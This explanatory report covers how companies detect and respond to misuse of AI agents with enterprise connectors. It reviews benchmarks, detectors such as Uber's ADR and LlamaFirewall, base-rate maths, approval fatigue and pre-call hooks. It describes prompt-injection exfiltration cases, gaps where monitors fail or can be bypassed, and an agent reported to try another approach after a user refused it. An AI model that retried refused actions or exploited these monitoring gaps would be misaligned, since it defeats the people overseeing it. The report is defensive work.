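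A program on each computer collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. A language model screens every session and passes any that aren't clearly harmless to a second model, which investigates them. The second model can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and Uber's policies to help it judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. Sessions that still look suspicious go to a human analyst.

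Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true positives and 49% to be false positives. The other 17% were real detections of harmless activity, most of it by Uber's own security testers. Complicated but legitimate sessions, such as the analysis of a large program, caused many of the false alarms.

Most of the true positives involved passwords or other credentials that someone had accidentally shared outside the company. Finding these is useful, but it doesn't show that ADR can catch an attacker. The analysts reviewed only the sessions that ADR had flagged, so the results don't show how many problems it missed. The percentages also don't give a false-positive rate, which would require the total number of alerts.

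Uber used a simpler check to catch credentials. It searched prompts for text that looked like a password or an access key and blocked those prompts before they reached the agent. Of the 212 different items the check flagged, 206 were real credentials. Li and colleagues note that such searches fail when detection depends on understanding what a tool does or why the agent is using it.

To measure how many attacks ADR misses, the researchers built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious. They based it on Uber's experience, but adapted some tasks from other benchmarks and had GPT-4 write some of the legitimate ones. ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 legitimate tasks, though with a sample of that size the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. It caught only one of the five attacks that abused an agent's permissions. That is worrying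 for connector sessions, but five cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

Li and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on the same tasks. Meta's LlamaFirewall caught eight attacks and flagged 40 legitimate tasks, so its alerts had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. On AgentDojo, an older public benchmark for prompt injection, LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 legitimate tasks. ADR caught all 38, with three false alarms. Uber's team designed both ADR and the harder benchmark, which gave ADR an advantage over its rivals. But LlamaFirewall caught 97% of attacks on AgentDojo and only 19% on the harder benchmark, so a good result on one benchmark may be a poor guide to performance on another.

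### What the test data leaves out

Attacks are far more common in these datasets than they are likely to be in a company's logs.

| Test data | Share of attacks or abnormal runs |
|---|---|
| RAS-Eval | 86% |
| ATBench | 50% |
| TraceAegis (inferred) | 50% |
| AgentDojo | 41% |
| Uber's benchmark | 14% |
| AegisMCP's smart home | 10% |

The proportion of sessions that are attacks affects precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and therefore the F1 score. It doesn't directly affect recall, which is calculated only from attack sessions, or the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless ones. With RAS-Eval's mix of sessions, about 99% of XGBoost's alerts would be correct. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 770 would be.

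The datasets also contain too few legitimate sessions to measure a very low false-positive rate. A fifth of RAS-Eval's legitimate sessions is only about 120. A detector could raise no false alarms on those 120 and still flag one in 100 legitimate sessions at a real company.

Researchers or their software created nearly all of the attacks in these tests. The researchers had to guess what an attacker would do, and most tests didn't let the attacker respond to the detector. Zhan and colleagues' attacks could include harmless extra steps, random delays and new destinations, but the researchers don't report separate results for these variations. Uber went further, using a program that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the most promising ones, judged partly by how harmless they look. Uber used the results to improve ADR before deployment, so those results aren't an independent test of ADR.

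The legitimate activity is also unlike office work. The benchmark agents carried out prepared tasks, and the smart-home data covers at most two days, too little to learn how a weekend differs from a working week. The data includes no employee tidying a mailbox before a holiday or covering for a sick colleague. Uber's deployment includes real employees, but ADR's results don't show whether their working hours helped it detect anything.

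These tests also provide little evidence of how well the detectors would catch misuse of stolen tokens, because all of them monitor calls that pass through an agent or its tools, and an intruder with a token can bypass both.

### Does any test isolate time of day or frequency?

None of these studies tests the effect of time of day separately. Zavrak's detectors had no timestamps, and Zavrak leaves modelling time to future work. TraceAegis uses the order of calls, but not the hour they were made or the gaps between them. AegisMCP has a rule about unlocking a door at night, but Zhan and colleagues don't test the detector with and without it.

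None of these tests isolates the effect of frequency either. AegisMCP's precision fell when the researchers removed its session summary, which includes the number of events. But the summary also includes the order of events and how soon they followed an installation, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the number of events. Shavit's test of agent sessions has a similar limit, because its detector combined the gaps between calls with changes in tools and parameters.

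*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a detector that is so far only a design. It would take 20 measurements of each call, including the time since the last call, the recent rate of calls and the age of the session. A statistical model would use these measurements to estimate which of six stages an attack had reached, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. The researchers worked through five known attacks on paper, chose the values of the measurements themselves, and included no legitimate sessions. They say that no existing benchmark has the labelled sessions they would need for a proper test.

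A separate test of call regularity was inconclusive. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) simulated 11 kinds of network traffic, including human browsing, AI agents and malware that contacts its controller at fixed intervals. RITA, a program that detects such malware, scored each kind from 0 to 1 for regularity. Every kind scored 0, even the simulated malware.

Sohail explains that RITA needs a minimum number of connections and that the 60-second malware runs didn't produce enough. Sohail attributes the agents' scores of 0 to the uneven pauses while a language model works out its next step. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the simulated agents made calls at regular intervals and also scored 0. The agent runs may also have been too short. Because RITA missed even the simulated malware, the test provides no evidence on whether regular timing would reveal a hostile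 agent.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of 90 studies published up to August 2026, doesn't fill the gap. It describes detectors that combine timing with other features, such as the order of actions and the flow of data. One method looks for repeated calls, which is close to a frequency signal, but it also compares the calls' contents and is meant to find agents stuck in a loop.

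Uber may have the data for a better test. It keeps its agent records for 13 months, long enough to learn when each employee normally works, including at weekends and during holidays. Researchers could run the same detector with and without the time of day, and then with and without the number of calls. They would still have to add attacks and choose when each one happened. If they put most of the attacks at night, the detector would do well for the same reason it can find late workers in the simulated CERT data.

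## How many alerts are false, and can anyone act in time?

Misuse is probably thousands of times rarer in a company's own logs than in the detectors' test data, and this rarity largely determines how many alerts are false.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for an imaginary site with a few dozen users. Its computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that each affect ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. The probability that an alarm (A) indicates a real intrusion (I) is then:

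$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid\neg I)}$$

P(A|I) is the detector's recall and P(A|¬I) is its false-positive rate. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, a third of its alarms are false. Lowering recall to 70% raises that share only to 42%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead raises it to about 98%. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are.

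Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He found no experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

The same calculation gives a discouraging result for connector sessions. Suppose, again using invented figures, that one action in 100,000 is misuse. With the likelihood ratio of 11.7 from the earlier example, the odds that an off-hours send is malicious are then about 1 to 8,600.

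Counting actions has the same problem. Suppose 6,250 employees each use an agent for eight hours a day, or 50,000 user-hours in total, and an alert goes off whenever an agent sends 12 or more emails in an hour. The company would get about 46 false alerts a day if the counts are Poisson (the earlier tail probability of 0.0009) and about 1,900 if they are bursty (0.039). If each alert takes five minutes to review, 46 would take one person about four hours, and 1,900 would keep 20 people busy all day.

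At four emails an hour each, these agents send 200,000 emails a day, of which two are malicious. Those two would rarely cause a burst. Even if each triggered an alert, only about 4% of alerts would come from malicious emails under the Poisson model, and 0.1% under the bursty one.

### Combining signals

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

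$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times LR_1\times LR_2\times LR_3$$

Suppose an email goes out at an unusual hour (11.7), to a new address (30), with customer records attached (50). Together, these likelihood ratios multiply the odds of misuse by 17,550, which raises its probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 15%. Roughly one such alert in seven would be real, a rate a security team could tolerate.

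Independence here means that an unusual hour doesn't make a new address or an attachment of customer records more likely, among either legitimate or malicious emails. An automated job that sends a new partner its first customer report at 02:00 breaks this assumption. A single business decision sets off all three signals, but multiplying the ratios treats them as unrelated.

Treating correlated features as independent can greatly overstate the probability that an alert is real. Suppose 5% of legitimate emails are off-hours, 2% go to new addresses and 1% contain customer records. If these features are independent, one legitimate email in 100,000, or two a day, has all three. If overnight jobs add 20 more such emails a day, the combined likelihood ratio falls from about 17,500 to 1,600, and the probability that an alert is real falls from 15% to 1.6%.

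The company can avoid this error by counting how often all three signals have occurred together in its past email. A month of logs at this volume contains about six million emails, enough to estimate how often such a rare combination occurs. The company could also exempt the overnight jobs, but then an attacker who gets instructions into one of them would be exempt too.

A rule that requires all three signals also misses most attacks. If 58.3% of malicious emails are off-hours, 60% go to new addresses and half contain customer records, 17.5% have all three features. An injected email sent during the working day can have at most the last two. If the detector ignores the hour, those two signals have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,500, so the probability of misuse is about 1.5%.

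### Log delay and the speed of theft

An alert about a finished theft can help investigators work out what happened, but it can't prevent the loss. The total delay includes the log's delay, the wait until the company's software fetches the file, the analyst's investigation and the time the response takes to have effect. OpenAI states a log delay of up to 30 minutes for 99% of events. If fetching takes another ten minutes and a quick investigation takes 20, an hour can pass before the response begins. The table shows what an alert triggered by the harmful action itself could still achieve by then.

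| Misuse | Situation after an hour | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One email with the payroll file | The recipient has the file | Warn the staff affected |
| A three-minute bulk export | The intruder has every record | Change any passwords in the stolen data |
| A file shared with an outsider | The outsider may not have opened it | Remove the access |
| An agent that runs every five minutes | 12 runs are over | Prevent the day's other 276 runs |
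| Deleted files | The files are gone from the account | Restore them if a copy exists |

An alert based on an earlier step is more likely to arrive in time to act on. At Cloudflare, an unfamiliar network address appeared four and a half days before the bulk export, so responding to it an hour late would hardly have mattered. A new agent with a dozen schedules is an equally useful warning if someone checks the agent before it has done much.

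False alerts also cause delays. A team that can investigate 300 alerts a day can't keep up with 1,900, and the real one may be near the end of the queue. A team may also choose to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. Waiting for more evidence makes sense if the intruder will probably come back, but it doesn't help when the theft takes a single email.

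### Choosing a response

The least disruptive response is to hold a single write, such as an outgoing email, until somebody approves it. If the alert is false, only that email is delayed. Pausing the agent stops all of its work, including scheduled jobs that others may depend on, but doesn't stop a thief who uses its token directly. Revoking the token can stop the thief, although an access token issued earlier may work until it expires, and the user then has to reconnect the service.

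Restoring data repairs damage instead of preventing it. It works for deleted files if the company notices before the last copy disappears, but it can't recall a sent email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone. That would help people focus on the writes they can't reverse.

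A response is worth its cost if the probability of misuse, p, is high enough:

$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

C is the cost of responding to a false alert, and L is the loss that the response would prevent in a real attack. Suppose a theft costs $20,000, holding an email costs $2 and pausing an agent costs $200. Pausing the agent is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above about 1%, so the three combined signals justify it, even with the overnight jobs. Holding an email is worthwhile above about 1 in 10,000, so an off-hours email, at 1 in 8,600, is just worth holding.

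That last result assumes that the reviewer of a held email always recognises a theft. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the average saving from a hold falls from about $2.30 to 32 cents, which is less than the hold costs. The company would also hold 10,000 off-hours emails a day. If employees reviewed their own agents' emails, each would have only one or two a day to check, but a dishonest employee would approve the theft.

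How an analyst labels a false alert also affects later alerts. In Microsoft's report on risky agents, "Confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" lets it keep flagging that activity. An analyst who hurriedly picks "Confirm safe" for a real attack could therefore suppress the next alert about it.

### Do people read approval requests?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term approval fatigue for people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which fits this description, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are probably about taste and not safety. Still, a plan gives the user something to judge, which a bare request to run a command often doesn't.

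Human review also did poorly in a study of office-style tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to decide on every action approved the out-of-scope ones 40.3% of the time.

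Another group first wrote rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" 81% of the time. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That rate may be higher because people who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, leaving a more lenient group to answer them. But even counting the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison isn't fully random. None of the seven actions came from an attacker, and some were fairly harmless, so the percentages don't measure how often people would approve a theft.

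More informative approval prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename all look fine, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

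In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, with one of four kinds of prompt. The table omits the kind that added only the details of the call.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
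| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Summarizing those facts may have helped further, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests, in a test where half the requests were attacks. Someone who sees one attack in 100,000 emails would probably be less alert.

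More approval prompts could make a company less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer let through 57% of dangerous actions when the system referred every action for review, compared with 42% when it referred 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to give such an attack a 40% chance of success if the system referred most routine actions. Because the simulation assumes a rate of fatigue, it shows how tired reviewers would affect a system but doesn't measure how quickly real reviewers tire.

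A company could measure this among its own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and planting errors to see whether users catch them. For connectors, the planted error could be a request to email a dummy payroll file to an outside address that the company controls.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that after they refused several requests, the agent tried another approach. If a user has just refused to let an agent email a file, the agent's next attempt to share that file deserves a closer look.

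### Checks before a call runs

An automated check can stop a write without waiting for a log or a person. Hossain and colleagues built one that records where each file's contents came from, compares proposed actions with the user's instructions, and blocks any that violate the instructions or that it can't assess. With an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, the check reduced runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without the check. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds.

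These results depended on a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. In a separate test with complete records, the check raised false alerts on five of 120 legitimate actions, or about 4%. At that rate, a system handling 200,000 emails a day would block more than 8,000 legitimate emails daily. Ordinary emails are probably easier to judge than the test cases, which the researchers matched to attacks. But the base-rate problem remains, and each false alert now interrupts somebody's work.

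Anthropic lets companies on its Enterprise plan supply their own check. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, before the model processes a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server run by the company or its security vendor and waits for "allow" or "deny". If the company has switched on "Validate tool calls", Anthropic does the same before any tool call runs. Anthropic lists working-hours controls among the possible uses, so a company could apply an off-hours rule this way. A better rule could combine the hour with the recipient, the attachment and the user's request, which the server can determine from the conversation and the time.

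The setting for tool calls is essential for stopping exfiltration. Anthropic's 5 August announcement, *Inference hooks* (2026), describes checks on prompts and on the responses that tools return, but a check on the response to "send_message" would come after the email had been sent. Checking responses is still useful against prompt injection, because the server may find hidden instructions before the model reads them.

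By default, the server has five seconds to answer, which is enough for software but not for an analyst. One answer covers all the tool calls in a response, so denying a suspicious email also blocks a harmless calendar update that Claude requested at the same time. The server receives text extracted from attachments but no images, so it would miss a photographed payroll sheet. An intruder who uses a stolen token directly at the mail service bypasses the check.

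The company also has to decide what happens if its server fails. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, requests go through without inspection by default. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server, notifies administrators and waits ten minutes before testing it again, although an administrator can restore the checks sooner. A three-minute theft could start and finish before the checks resume. Blocking requests when the server fails would prevent this, but an outage would then stop everyone's work with Claude.

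Before blocking anything, the company can run the server in "shadow mode", where it returns its answers but every request goes ahead. This is a good way to measure the false-positive rate on the company's own traffic, which is missing from most of the detector tests.

For agents with their own Entra identities, Microsoft's risk-based access rules check the agent's risk level when it asks for a token, not each time it makes a call. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that without such a rule, an agent can keep operating indefinitely after Microsoft has flagged it. The company needs separate rules for agents' own identities and for "agent users", which have human-like access to mailboxes and Teams. Microsoft advises trying the rules in report-only mode first.

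When a person's login looks suspicious, an access rule can require a second proof of identity. An agent can't provide one, so the rule can only allow or refuse the token, according to a post on Microsoft Tech Community. Refusal may come late, because Microsoft's detections can take up to 48 hours to appear. These rules could stop a theft that continues for days but would seldom prevent a quick one.

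### The cost to employees' privacy

A baseline of each employee's working hours can reveal that someone is awake at 4 a.m. every night, never works on a certain day of the week or has begun to start late. An employer could use it to judge performance, and an intruder could use it to choose a time when nobody is watching.

Inference hooks send a server the conversation, the tool calls with their results, and the text of attachments. If an employee asked Claude about an illness or a dispute with a manager, the security team's software would receive the question, and an outside vendor might too. The company can exempt custom roles it has created from the hooks, but the obvious candidates, such as lawyers and personnel staff, also handle some of the data most worth stealing.

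A company can limit the monitoring of personal hours to detecting stolen tokens, where it helps most. It could also store only a count for each hour of the week and show analysts the result only for emails that other signals have already flagged.
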